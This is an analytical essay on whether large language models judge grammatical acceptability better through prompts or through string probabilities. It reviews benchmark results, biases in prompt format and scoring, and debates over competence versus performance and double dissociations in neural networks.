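By 2024, some models already judged grammar more accurately through prompts than through string probabilities. *How to Make the Most of LLMs' Grammatical Knowledge for Acceptability Judgments* (Ide, Nishida and colleagues, 2024) tested models on BLiMP, a benchmark with 1,000 minimal pairs for each of 67 English sentence patterns. The instruction-tuned version of Llama-3 70B preferred the grammatical sentence in 77.1% of pairs by string probability and in 88.9% when it answered yes/no prompts. A majority vote of 20 people scored 88.6%. Prompts also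 scored higher in four of the other five models. The exception was the base version of the same Llama model, which scored 79.6% by probability and 73.6% by prompt. According to Pasternak, Song and colleagues also found a slight advantage for prompts in sufficiently large models.

The results differed in Chinese, where string probabilities beat yes/no prompts in five of the six models that Ide and colleagues tested. Hu and Levy had found the opposite in their small Mandarin experiment, which used a different model and prompt. Strong models' answers are therefore not always more accurate than their string probabilities.

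*FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) is a more recent test on English. It contains three versions of BLiMP, one with common words, one with rare words and one with very rare words, each with 67,000 pairs. The table gives each model's average accuracy over the three versions.

| Model | String probability | Yes/no prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B, base | 77.3% | 52.9% |
| Mistral 7B, base | 78.1% | 73.0% |
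| Qwen2.5 7B, base | 77.9% | 81.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 74.9% | 79.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B, base | 77.4% | 81.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, base | 75.3% | 82.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B, base | 76.6% | 85.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B, instruction-tuned | 58.9% | 88.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, instruction-tuned | 76.4% | 85.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B, instruction-tuned | 75.2% | 87.2% |

Prompting is more accurate than comparing string probabilities in eight of the ten models, including five base models, so the reversal does not require instruction tuning. Among the base models, the accuracy of string probabilities stays between 75% and 78% regardless of model size. Prompted accuracy ranges from near chance to 86%, so it accounts for most of the change since 2023.

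Instruction tuning improved the answers of all three models that White and Arase tested both with and without it. They also write that tuning consistently made string probabilities less accurate, but in their figures, accuracy rose slightly for Llama and fell from 77.4% to 58.9% for Gemma. They suggest that after tuning, the probability of a sentence on its own may partly reflect how well it suits a dialogue.

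Some of the difference from the earlier studies probably comes from scoring. Suppose a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.9 after a good sentence and 0.7 after its bad counterpart. Hu and Levy required "Yes" to be more probable than "No" for the good sentence and less probable for the bad one, so this model would get half credit. Ide and colleagues and White and Arase required only that "Yes" be more probable after the good sentence than after the bad one, so it would get full credit. Their rule is closer to direct measurement, which also compares two sentences without a cut-off, and so makes the comparison fairer. It would probably have narrowed the gap reported in 2023, because a model inclined to answer "Yes" to everything would have lost less credit. Weak models can still score poorly under this rule, and Gemma 4 E4B scores barely above chance.

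### The direction depends on the construction

Average scores hide differences between parts of the grammar. White and Arase report separate results for the patterns that changed most when rare words replaced common ones. The table shows the results for six of these patterns, using only common words and averaged over six base models. They show how much the gap can vary within one group of models, but the six patterns are not a representative sample of BLiMP.

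| What the pair tests | String probability | Yes/no prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Whether "himself" or "herself" refers to the right noun | 65.3% | 90.5% |
| Whether a verb can drop its object | 66.6% | 87.0% |
| Whether a verb can mean causing something to happen | 73.3% | 93.1% |
| Agreement despite a distracting noun in a relative clause | 65.5% | 82.3% |
| Questions with a missing subject | 94.2% | 80.2% |
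| Questions with a missing subject, over a longer distance | 95.7% | 75.5% |

The agreement result is especially relevant because "The keys to the cabinet" poses a similar difficulty in a shorter phrase. When asked, these models identify the right verb more often than their probabilities would suggest. But on questions with a missing subject, they do much better when judged by probability than when asked.

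Ide and colleagues also tried a compromise between the methods, putting "The following sentence is grammatically acceptable" before each sentence and then comparing string probabilities. This beat ordinary string probability for every model in both languages. In English, yes/no prompts did better than the compromise on agreement for most models, but worse on sentences that leave out repeated words and on those with quantifiers such as "every". Ide and colleagues suspected that differences in sentence length might explain this, but their analysis did not support that explanation.

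### Stress marks and rare words

Pasternak offers an explanation for at least some reversals. In his test, the context determines which word should be stressed. In answer to "Who did Phil give a book to?", "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is natural and "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" is odd. He wrote 282 pairs of this kind, some with "only", "too" or "usually", and marked the stress in eight ways, including capitals, bold and italics. He tested 17 instruction-tuned models with between 600 million and 35 billion parameters.

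String probabilities were more accurate than chance in every model, and more accurate than the prompts in the smaller models. Forced-choice prompts became more accurate as model size increased, and they were significantly more accurate than string probabilities in five of 34 cases, counting two wordings for each model. Four of the five were in the three largest Gemma 4 models, where the margin was wide, and the best score was 95.3%. Total size was not the only factor, since prompted accuracy dipped in the two models that use only some of their parameters for each token, one of which was the largest in the study.

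Pasternak proposes that models seldom add bold or capitals unless the preceding text already has some. Both sentences in a pair would then be improbable for reasons unrelated to where the stress falls, so their probabilities would be a poor guide. A forced-choice prompt includes the marked sentences in the input, so it matters less that the model would be unlikely to write them.

His second experiment tested this idea by replacing the usual marks with random symbols, as in "Lucy only $:#swam#:$ yesterday". If he was right, the stranger marks should lower accuracy more for string probabilities than for forced-choice prompts. Accuracy fell for both methods, and it fell more for string probabilities in nearly every model. Forced choice was significantly better in twelve cases, up from five. String probabilities still lost more accuracy when he allowed for their often higher starting scores,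 which gave them further to fall.

Rare words and random symbols have different effects. When White and Arase replaced common words with very rare ones, the accuracy of string probabilities in the base models fell by about 1.5 percentage points on average, while that of yes/no prompts fell by about 3.4. The studies used different prompts, which may account for some of the contrast. Random symbols also leave the grammar of the sentence unchanged, whereas a rare verb may require the model to know whether it can take an object. One pair depends on knowing that "flounce" normally cannot. On a selection of patterns where the models had declined, three native speakers also did worse with very rare words, choosing the right sentence in 87.7% of decisions, compared with 97.7% for common words. Pasternak's explanation therefore fits sentences that look strange better than sentences with unfamiliar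 vocabulary.

### Inferences beyond the literal meaning

*Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Cho, May 2026) extended the comparison to scalar implicature. A listener who hears "The movie is good" may conclude that it is not excellent, because the speaker could have chosen the stronger word. The literal meaning does not rule out an excellent movie. People make this inference readily for pairs such as "some" and "all", and less often for pairs such as "warm" and "hot".

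Cho tested 60 pairs of words in 6,000 sets of sentences, using three Flan-T5 models and three Qwen2 models. To measure directly whether a model inferred "not excellent" from "good", she compared the probabilities of "The movie is not excellent" and "The movie is excellent" after "The movie is good". She also prompted each model, either with a yes/no question about whether one conclusion followed or by asking it to choose between the two. The models made the inference more often when prompted in nearly all conditions, apart from some yes/no results in the smaller Flan-T5 models. The two measurements were only weakly correlated, and in a few cases the correlation was slightly negative.

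This is weaker evidence for a reversal than it seems. The sentence with "not" is longer, so it tends to have a lower string probability, and the study describes no correction for length. In the forced-choice prompts, the inference was always option 1. A model that preferred "1" would therefore appear to make the inference every time, and most of the Qwen2 results with these prompts show no variation between pairs of words, which is what that preference would produce. People's responses do vary, so even a model that did draw the inference every time would not match them. Cho concludes that neither method is consistently better.

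### Why a reversed gap is harder to describe

In 2023, "strong implicit and weak explicit knowledge" described the results reasonably well. It still fits a model such as Gemma 4 E4B, whose probabilities are right for 77% of the pairs but whose answers are close to chance. The native speaker is a good comparison for that pattern, which also fits Hu and Levy's proposal that string probabilities reflect a model's competence and its answers reflect performance.

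On that proposal, though, answers should not be much better than the competence behind them. Fatigue or confusion can keep a speaker from using what they know, but cannot give them knowledge they lack. The instruction-tuned Gemma 4 31B answers correctly for 88.3% of pairs, while its probabilities are right for only 58.9%. Either its answers draw on knowledge that its string probabilities do not reflect, or other influences on those probabilities obscure its knowledge of grammar. Either way, we cannot treat string probability as a full measure of what the model knows implicitly. If we did, we would have to conclude that instruction tuning destroyed most of Gemma's implicit grammar while improving its judgments about the same sentences.

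A learner who was taught the rules seems a better match for a reversed gap, since they may correct an error on paper and then make it in conversation. But a learner's history usually helps to explain which rules show this pattern, as it does for the third-person -s. No comparable history explains why base models do better on agreement when asked for a judgment but better on questions with missing subjects when measured by probability, since they learned both from the same kind of training.

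Defenders of the comparison can point out that people are inconsistent too. Ellis describes explicit knowledge as patchy, so one learner could know the rule for agreement well and the rule for questions badly. Reversals therefore do not refute the comparison, but they do make it less informative. The native-speaker version predicted that a model's probabilities would do better than its answers. Defenders who accept either result have to specify in advance which models and constructions will show which gap, and the human distinction alone gives them no basis for doing so.

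### Models that cannot be tested

Researchers can compare a model's judgments with its token probabilities only if they have access to those probabilities. Hu and Levy left out ChatGPT and GPT-4 because OpenAI did not provide them for its chat models, and Hu and Frank excluded closed models for the same reason. OpenAI also stopped providing probabilities for arbitrary tokens from another model, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct.

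Repeatedly questioning a closed model can estimate the probability of a short answer, but it is impractical for whole sentences. If a researcher asks the same yes/no question 1,000 times, the proportion of "Yes" answers roughly estimates that answer's probability. If each word in a ten-word sentence has a probability of one in a hundred, the sentence has a probability of one in 10²⁰, so the researcher could sample text for years without seeing it once.

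Researchers can therefore usually see a closed model's answers but not its probabilities. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) notes that prompting is useful when a model's probabilities or weights are not public. But whether a closed model answers a question about "The keys to the cabinet" correctly or not, researchers cannot check if its probabilities favour the right verb. The evidence for reversed gaps comes mostly from open models with no more than 72 billion parameters, and it is not known whether the most capable closed models show a gap in either direction.

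## How much of the answer depends on how the question is put?

A gap between a model's answers and its string probabilities may come from the wording of the question and have little to do with grammar. Some models tend to answer "yes" whatever the sentence, and some tend to pick whichever sentence comes first. People show similar tendencies when they fill in questionnaires, so these effects alone don't distinguish models from humans. But before drawing conclusions from the gap, researchers need to know how much of it would disappear if they asked differently.

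### Leaning towards "yes"

In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) asked three OpenAI models, ChatGPT and two versions of GPT-3 (davinci2 and davinci3), "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" They used 80 sentences from eight areas of grammar, half of them ungrammatical, and presented each sentence ten times. An accurate judge would have said "yes" half the time, but 74.7% of the models' answers were "yes".

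| Model | "Yes" answers | Accuracy | Good sentences accepted | Bad sentences accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci2 | 60.0% | 59.0% | 69% | 51% |
| davinci3 | 89.1% | 55.6% | 95% | 84% |
| ChatGPT | 75.0% | 57.0% | 82% | 68% |

The last two columns can be calculated from the other two, because half the sentences were good. All three models accepted good sentences more often than bad ones, by 11 to 18 percentage points. They differed much more in how often they answered "yes". Because davinci3 did so very often, a test using only good sentences would make it look like an excellent judge.

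People tend to agree with statements regardless of their content, which survey researchers call acquiescence bias. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) cites an estimate of about 10% for this bias in humans and tests for it in five newer models, using legal texts. Braun asked questions that named two options, such as whether a contract clause was "Valid" or "Void", and then rephrased them as yes/no questions about the first option ("Is this clause valid?"). In English, the share of answers favouring that option was between 15 and 41 percentage points lower with the yes/no questions, the reverse of the human tendency.

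Braun's counts don't support his conclusion that the models favour the word "no" regardless of what it means. He bases it on "no" also being common when he asked "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?". But GPT-4o chose the first option 2,129 times when it saw both, so consistent answers to the "disagree" question would have included 2,129 "no"s, and it gave 1,476. The other four models also said "no" less often than consistency required. In the English data, an option did worse when it was the only one in the question. Either the models tend to reject a lone option, or they had favoured it in the two-option question because it was always named first there.

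The bias towards particular answers varies with the model and the material. In the *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark*, many models favoured "yes" or "maybe", and newer models had a weaker preference for "yes". That weaker preference lowered their accuracy somewhat, because "yes" was the correct answer to a disproportionate number of the questions.

### Which sentence comes first

A forced-choice prompt avoids "yes" and "no", but a model may prefer option 1 whatever it contains. Song and colleagues therefore present every pair twice, with the good sentence first in prompt p₁ and second in prompt p₂, and take half the sum of the two log odds:

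Δ = ½ × [ln(P("1" | p₁) / P("2" | p₁)) + ln(P("2" | p₂) / P("1" | p₂))]

Suppose (the figures are invented) that a model gives the good sentence a probability of 0.80 when it comes first and 0.30 when it comes second, with the rest going to the bad sentence. The log odds are ln(0.80 / 0.20), or 1.39, in the first order and ln(0.30 / 0.70), or −0.85, in the second. The model is right in one order and wrong in the other, but the average of the two log odds is 0.27, so on balance it favors the good sentence, with a probability equivalent to about 57%.

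The preference for the first position, measured as half the difference between the two log odds, is 1.12. In this example, position matters about four times as much as grammar. A researcher who used only one order would have recorded either a fairly confident success or a clear failure, depending on the order.

Counterbalancing corrects for position bias exactly only if being first adds the same amount to the log odds in both orders. It can also give a model credit that a person wouldn't get. A model with a very strong preference for the first position would answer "1" every time and be right half the time, but its counterbalanced score could still be 100% if its confidence in "1" dropped slightly whenever the bad sentence came first. A person who always picked the first sentence would score 50%, because an experimenter can't see how close they came to picking the other one.

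Pasternak likewise scores the yes/no answers to both sentences of a pair together, so a constant lean towards either word cancels out. The models he tested still generally did better with forced choice, so such a lean can't be the whole reason yes/no prompts are harder. He suggests that seeing both sentences makes it clearer what the question is about. "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" is a good sentence on its own, and a model that sees only that sentence, after a question about who received the book, has to work out that it is being asked about the stress.

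### The first token and the written answer

Comparing the next-token probabilities of two answers can mislead if the model would normally start its reply with some other word. In another invented example, a model asked whether a sentence is grammatical gives "The" a probability of 0.97, "No" 0.002 and "Yes" 0.001. The comparison yields "No" based on only 0.3% of the probability, even though the model might have gone on to write "The sentence is grammatical".

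*My Answer is C* (2024) compared first-token scores with written answers to multiple-choice questions and found that the scores differed greatly from what instruction-tuned models wrote. The scores were also more sensitive to prompt format and more biased towards particular options. *Look at the Text* (2024) found that written answers were more robust to changes in the question's wording, except for a Mistral model whose first tokens matched its written answers. For that model, the two methods were about equally robust.

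Recent models can strongly favour one way of starting an answer. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) made models begin their solutions to maths problems with tokens they ranked lower, then checked whether the finished solutions were right. With the base version of Gemma 4 31B, accuracy was 70% after the most likely first token and 55% after the twentieth most likely. The instruction-tuned version gave its most likely first token a probability of 0.995 and the twentieth less than one in a million, but its accuracy was nearly the same with either. After tuning, the first token's probability mostly reflected how the model usually words its openings.

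This problem is smaller for grammar questions that require a one-word answer. Song and colleagues reduce it further by adding "My answer is" after the question and measuring the probabilities of what comes next. Pasternak does the same in some of his prompts.

### How much of the sensitivity comes from scoring

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that models are less sensitive to wording than earlier studies suggested. They tested seven models on six general benchmarks, with 12 versions of each prompt. They scored the answers first with the usual automatic methods, then by having another language model judge whether each reply matched the correct answer. On a set of science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy under the usual scoring ranged from 25% to 90% across prompts, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With the second method, the standard deviation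 was half a point. The ranking of the four open models also became much more consistent across prompts, with the average correlation rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

The usual method for scoring multiple-choice questions was to compare the probabilities of the possible answers. Studies of grammar score their prompts the same way, so some of the variation they find between prompts may also come from the scoring.

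The average can stay steady while individual answers change. Hua and colleagues had people mark the replies to 300 questions under all 12 prompts. For 73% of the questions, the replies were either all right or all wrong. For the other 27%, at least one prompt changed the result, but gains and losses largely balanced, so the average stayed steady. A judgment–probability gap concerns particular sentences, so these changes are more relevant to it than the stable average. However, none of the six benchmarks tested grammar, and the proportion of questions with consistent results ranged from 52% for difficult science questions to 88% for short factual ones.

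*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) measures how much small changes to a prompt alter the combinations of input words that influence a model's output. Across 50 open models, this measure agreed well with how consistent the answers were, but it also detected finer differences. A model can therefore give the same answer to two versions of a question while relying on somewhat different parts of the input.

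### The exchange in PNAS

Dentella and colleagues presented their results in *PNAS* as evidence against the view that language models have human-like knowledge of grammar. Besides the bias towards "yes", they reported that the models' answers to the same sentence often varied. Over ten presentations of a sentence, a model gave its less common answer 1.84 times on average, out of a maximum of five. The 80 native speakers they tested were far more accurate on ungrammatical sentences, and their answers became more consistent with repetition, while the models' did not.

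Some of this instability comes from the way programs generate text. Dentella and colleagues used the default settings, under which a program picks tokens partly at random, so a model's answer can change even though its probabilities stay the same. People can also remember what they said last time, while a model has that information only if its earlier answers are still in the prompt. Dentella and colleagues argue that randomness should affect how a model phrases an answer, not whether the answer is yes or no. They also checked whether random variation was hiding better judgments and found that it was not, since the share of "yes" answers rose to 85.0% when they counted only each model's more frequent answer to each sentence.

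Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, re-tested the models by writing a counterpart for each of the 80 sentences to make minimal pairs, then comparing string probabilities. The two GPT-3 models scored at or near the maximum in every area except centre embedding, where one clause sits inside another ("The trophy that the athlete who the restaurant had hired…"). People did no better than chance on the centre-embedded sentences. The differences in probability also predicted which sentences people accepted, with correlations of about 0.7 in absolute value.

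They also repeated the questions using the exact prompt the human participants had seen. Dentella and colleagues had let the models answer freely but had asked people to press C for correct or N for incorrect. With the C/N prompt, the yes-bias disappeared in all four models tested except davinci2. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 were more accurate than the people.

The result for davinci3 is the most useful for understanding the gap. Changing the format of the question removed its bias towards "yes", but its answers remained close to chance, even though its string probabilities favoured the right sentence in nearly every pair. Its poor judgment therefore may not depend on the format, although a different change might still improve it.

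Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024), in *Reply to Hu et al*, object that people had judged one sentence at a time, while the re-test gave models the easier job of comparing two. They looked for a cut-off in string probability that would separate good sentences from bad ones. Even the best cut-off classified only 60% of sentences correctly for davinci2 and 58% for davinci3, about as accurate as the models' original answers.

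This doesn't show that the models fail to distinguish good sentences from bad ones, because length and rare words also affect string probabilities. Researchers compare minimal pairs for that reason. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) reviews the dispute and mostly agrees with Hu and colleagues, concluding that the negative results "should be strongly qualified". It also notes that a preference between two sentences can be stronger or weaker even if each sentence is simply grammatical or not.

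Leivada and colleagues have a stronger argument when they ask for people and models to do the same task. Hu and colleagues compared human judgments with the probabilities models assign to strings, which can't be measured directly in people. But this argument also counts against the original study, where people pressed one of two keys and models gave open-ended answers. The C/N re-test came closer to giving both the same task, and the newer models did well on it.

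A task put in the same words may not be equally hard for people and language models. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites work by Firestone on how giving a task to people and machines in different ways can hide what either can do. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) points out that a test result can mislead in either direction, since an anxious student may fail despite knowing the material and a cheat may pass without knowing it.

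Both sides found problems in the other's marking. Leivada and colleagues complain that Hu and colleagues accepted "I will be meeting with John and Karen C" as correct because it ended in the right letter. In *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans*, Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues (2025) re-marked the free answers from a later study by Dentella's group and judged that 25% of the original marks were wrong or ungenerous.

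### People's judgments also shift

People's judgments of sentences, like models' answers, depend on how they are collected. Linguists have long known this about people. Carson Schütze devoted much of a 1996 book on grammaticality judgments to such effects, including those of instructions and sentence order. The native speakers whom Dentella and colleagues tested became more accurate as the same sentences were repeated. Pasternak also cites work by Sprouse and colleagues in which forced choice detected differences in acceptability better than ratings of single sentences did.

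Qiu, Duan and Cai (2024), in *Grammaticality Representation in ChatGPT as Compared to Linguists and Laypeople*, compared ChatGPT with people on 148 grammatical phenomena that Sprouse, Schütze and Almeida had studied. ChatGPT rated sentences against a reference sentence, rated them on a seven-point scale, and chose between the two sentences in a pair. Qiu and colleagues attribute their results partly to the three tasks and partly to differences in how people and models process language.

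Format can have a large effect on how well people answer. Goldberg and colleagues gave 120 people short puzzles about who had kissed or avoided whom. Those who could reread the text while answering got 85.2% right, compared with 73.0% for those who saw the text and the question one after the other. This was a test of comprehension, but it shows that changing the layout alone can lower people's accuracy by 12 percentage points.

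The same people rated seven sentences for grammaticality. They gave "The key to the drawers are on the table" an average of 4.71 out of 7, above the midpoint of 4, even though the verb should be "is". GPT-4o gave 2 out of 7 to a new sentence with the same error. When the researchers then asked GPT-4o for the ratings that professional linguists would give, its rating for "Rats rats rat rat rats" rose from 2 to 7, but its rating for the sentence with the agreement error stayed at 2.

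GPT-4o's change of rating is reasonable because the question was different. Linguists accept strings like the one about rats because the grammar allows them, however hard they are to read. A person told to answer as a linguist might also give a higher rating. Listing the same two sentences in the opposite order doesn't change the question, so an answer that changes with the order is a mistake, whether it comes from a person or a model.

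People and models seem to differ mainly in the size of their answer preferences. The acquiescence effect in people is about 10%, while davinci3 answered "yes" to 84% of bad sentences. But a small change to the prompt removed that bias, and the newer models in Braun's study tended towards "no" instead. The first-token problem has no human counterpart, because researchers don't score a person's answer by the word they were most likely to begin with. The problem results from how researchers read the model's output, so it is little evidence of how the model judges sentences.

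### What remains when the format is controlled

Song and colleagues controlled for most of these effects. They used 1,048 minimal pairs and eight prompts, some forced-choice and some about one sentence at a time. They averaged the forced-choice results over both orders and added "My answer is" to avoid the first-token problem. Most of their 21 models were accurate by both their answers and their string probabilities, but the two measures were often right on different pairs.

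Agreement between prompts and string probabilities, measured by Cohen's kappa, was about 0.25, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If each method were right for 85% of pairs and their mistakes were unrelated, they would agree on 74.5% of pairs. At the same accuracy, a kappa of 0.25 means they would agree on about 81%, and so give opposite answers for nearly one pair in five.

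Neither a preference for the first option nor an unusual opening word explains this disagreement well. Random variation between prompts might explain part of it. If two wordings of the same question also disagreed on one pair in five, the disagreement between answers and string probabilities would not be unusual. Hua and colleagues found some change on 27% of questions, but this figure is not directly comparable because it includes any change across 12 prompts, and two prompts chosen at random would disagree less often. A better test would compare pairs of prompts on the same grammar items. If two wordings agree with each other much better than either agrees with the string probabilities, format alone does not explain the gap.

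## Does it matter that both measurements come from one network?

Even if better wording cannot close the gap between a model's answers and its string probabilities, a more basic reason to doubt that the gap separates two kinds of knowledge is that the same parameters produce both measurements. When a researcher asks a model whether "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" is acceptable, the probability of "Yes" is a next-token probability, like the ones that make up the sentence's string probability. Only the preceding text differs.

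For a sentence S and a question q, the prompted judgment is:

J(S) = log P("Yes" | q, S) − log P("No" | q, S)

Both terms are log probabilities of a token given the text before it, and so is every term in the sum that gives the string probability. With people, a psychologist can at least suppose that rapid speech and rule-naming draw on different stores of knowledge, one filled by exposure and the other by lessons. With a model, asking the question q only changes the context given to the same network. According to the objection, "implicit" and "explicit" are therefore labels for two uses of that network.

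The premises are correct, so nobody should start by assuming that there are two systems. But the premises do not show that the two measurements must agree, or that a disagreement cannot reflect different knowledge.

### A model that is only a table

Imagine a language model that is just a table. Each row is for one stretch of text and lists the probability of every possible next token. A researcher finds the probability of "The keys are here" on its own by multiplying entries from the rows for the empty text, "The", "The keys" and "The keys are". The researcher finds the prompted judgment by looking up the row for the question followed by the sentence and comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No".

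Here are some entries from two such tables, with invented figures.

| Text so far | Next token | Table A | Table B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The keys | are | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| The keys | is | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Is this sentence acceptable? The keys are here. | Yes | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Is this sentence acceptable? The keys is here. | Yes | 0.20 | 0.90 |

If "here" is equally probable after either verb, the good sentence is four times as probable as the bad one in both tables. But the answers about the two sentences are correct in Table A and wrong in Table B. The last two rows can take any values, and changing them affects only the probabilities of texts that begin with the question. So the answers and the string probabilities can disagree even though they come from the same model.

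Agreement between the two measurements wouldn't prove much either. Table A's answers match its string probabilities, but its rows are not connected, so the answers cannot be based on the string probabilities.

### What shared parameters add

No real model stores such a table. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, it would need about 10⁴⁷ rows just for ten-token texts, while the largest open models in these studies have about 70 billion parameters. Each parameter therefore helps compute the entries for a vast number of rows, so a training step that improves one entry also changes others.

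Bullinaria gives a small example of this in *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (2005). He partly trained a network to pronounce written words, then measured how extra practice on other words changed its error on "tint". Practice on "dint" reduced the error, because both words need the same change to the parameters. Practice on "pint", with its long vowel, increased the error, and practice on "comb" made little difference. Practice on "dint" even reduced the error more than practice on "tint" itself, because the network already pronounced "tint" well enough to learn little from it.

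Training a network on one task can therefore help, harm or barely affect its performance on another. A language model's design doesn't determine which of these happens between using the right verb and answering a question about it. White and Arase's results suggest that it varies, since instruction tuning slightly improved both measurements in Llama 3.1 70B but moved them in opposite directions in Gemma 4 31B.

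### Katzir's argument

Katzir claimed in 2023 that models' behaviour directly reflects their competence, and that "when they fail it is their competence that is at fault". If so, the gap can't be explained by models knowing more than their answers reveal. Hu and Levy take Katzir's reason to be that a model's architecture and parameters, together with the preceding text, fully determine its next-word probabilities, and that the model computes these probabilities every time anyone uses it.

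String probabilities are behaviour in this sense, and so are answers. Suppose a model gives "are" a higher probability than "is" after "The keys to the cabinet" but accepts the sentence with "is" when asked. If behaviour directly reflects competence, the model both has and lacks competence in agreement. Katzir's defenders could say that the model has one competence for continuing text and another for answering questions. That avoids the contradiction but concedes the split that the one-network objection was meant to rule out.

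Something could obstruct a model's knowledge even if its output is fixed. A pocket calculator's circuits and the keys pressed determine what it displays, but an eight-digit screen may be too short to show a product that the calculator has computed correctly. Researchers have to vary the test conditions to find out whether something similar happens in a model.

Firestone, in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), had already argued for this, mainly with image-recognition systems in mind. He modeled the approach on research with infants and animals. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one resting on a surface. Poor control of their hands had hidden what they knew. Fairer conditions can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees might fail to learn English only because they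 have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. He learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the syntax.

Firestone proposes three ways to compare people and machines fairly: impose human limits on the machine, impose the machine's limits on people, or give each a version of the task that suits it. Measuring string probability is like measuring how long infants stare, because it doesn't require the model to understand a question. That was a good reason to prefer it in 2023, when most models did worse on prompts. For a model that does better on prompts, the obstacle may be the string probability measurement.

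Andrew Lampinen applied the idea of fair conditions to grammar in 2023. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* recounts that Lakretz and colleagues had found people better than language models at agreement across nested clauses, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

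The examples in the prompt did not change the models' parameters, so those parameters could already support correct agreement in a suitable context. Katzir could reply that the models learned something from the prompt, and Hu and Levy describe such examples as an opportunity to learn. A handful of examples might have supplied a shortcut, though they seem too few to teach nested agreement from scratch. The human participants had also received training, so this reply does not restore the original conclusion that people were better at the task.

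Katzir also claimed that extra time does not help a model. An experimental model that Geiping and colleagues built in 2025 is a clearer counterexample than worked examples or written reasoning, because the prompt stays the same. The model repeats an internal computation before each prediction, and researchers can set the number of repetitions. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* shows how the model filled in a missing word in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and had to buy larger jars because something was too big. After a few repetitions, the model rated "jars" more likely, and after more it rated "glow sticks" more likely. An ordinary model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so Katzir's claim remains true when such a model answers with a single "Yes" or "No" without writing out any reasoning first.

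### Opposite deficits in one network

Simulations of brain damage from the early 1990s show that a single network can produce a double dissociation, the form of dissociation that neuropsychologists have found most persuasive. The gap between a language model's judgments and its probabilities could therefore be a dissociation even though both measurements come from one network.

Researchers have often taken a double dissociation, a pair of opposite deficits in two people, as evidence of two separate systems. *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* (Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson, 2024) explains the reasoning with a damaged knee. A person with a bad knee may be able to walk but not run, because both activities use the knee and running demands more of it. It would be much harder to explain in this way why a second person could run but not walk.

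Two patients with reading disorders are an example of a strong case. Bullinaria reports that patient CAV read 55% of abstract words and 36% of concrete words correctly, while patient PW read 13% of abstract words and 67% of concrete words correctly, so each did better than the other on one kind of word. If both kinds depended on a single resource and the patients differed only in how much of it they had left, one patient should have done at least as well as the other on both.

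In *Deep dyslexia*, Plaut and Shallice (1993) reproduced this pattern in a network that read 40 words, half concrete and half abstract, in similar-looking pairs such as "tart" and "tact". The network turned letters into a meaning and the meaning into sounds. It represented each meaning as a set of features, with more features for concrete words than for abstract ones.

Two sets of connections helped produce the meaning. A direct route ran from the letters through ten intermediate units to the features. A loop ran from the features to ten "clean-up" units and back, pulling an approximate meaning towards the exact meaning of a known word. The trained network read every word correctly. Plaut and Shallice then removed connections at random, repeating each kind of damage 50 times. The table shows some of the averages.

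| Connections removed | Concrete words read correctly | Abstract words read correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of those from letters to intermediate units | 52.7% | 25.4% |
| 10% of those from intermediate units to features | 54.8% | 26.6% |
| 50% of those from features to clean-up units | 43.5% | 56.4% |
| 70% of those from features to clean-up units | 28.4% | 42.7% |
| 70% of those from clean-up units to features | 12.2% | 21.6% |

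Damage to the direct route mainly impaired the network's performance on abstract words, while severe damage to the loop mainly impaired its performance on concrete ones. Moderate damage to the loop did not clearly affect one kind more than the other. Concrete words have many features, so they activate the clean-up units strongly, and the loop can often correct the rough version of their meaning that a damaged direct route produces. Abstract words depend less on the loop and more on the direct route, so the network still gets many of them right when the loop is badly damaged.

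Activity in the undamaged network supported this explanation. The clean-up units were close to fully on or fully off for concrete words but stayed near the middle for abstract words. Plaut and Shallice had also expected abstract words to be closer to their final meanings before the loop took effect, but found the opposite.

Every word used both routes, and no part of the network was designed for only concrete or only abstract words. The 1995 analysis of the same network, *Double dissociation without modularity*, stresses that it has no separable components and that its specialisation does not correspond neatly to its structure. Individual networks could also show different deficits after equivalent damage, so drawing conclusions from single patients is risky.

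### How much the simulations prove

Bullinaria accepts the result but questions the phrase "without modularity". The two damaged sites contribute differently to the two kinds of word, so he sees the disagreement as one about what to call a module. In his own simulations, which used networks with only one route, the regular items were easier to learn and damage usually destroyed the irregular ones first, which is a single dissociation like the runner's knee.

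He did get apparent double dissociations in small networks, where losing one unit could change an answer, but they disappeared when he added more units. He recommends using tens or even hundreds of times as many hidden units as the task requires. This warning applies more to opposite deficits in individual networks than to the averages in the table, each of which comes from 50 rounds of damage.

Malharin and colleagues tried a simpler network, in which letters connected directly to features and the features connected to one another. They damaged 100 copies. When they removed connections between letters and features, most copies did worse on abstract words, but at every level of damage some did worse on concrete words. They count these exceptions as a double dissociation. That is a low standard, since random variation around a modest average difference would produce some exceptions. *Why Double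 Dissociations Don't Mean Much* likewise attributes the apparent double dissociations in another single-mechanism network to the tails of a bell curve.

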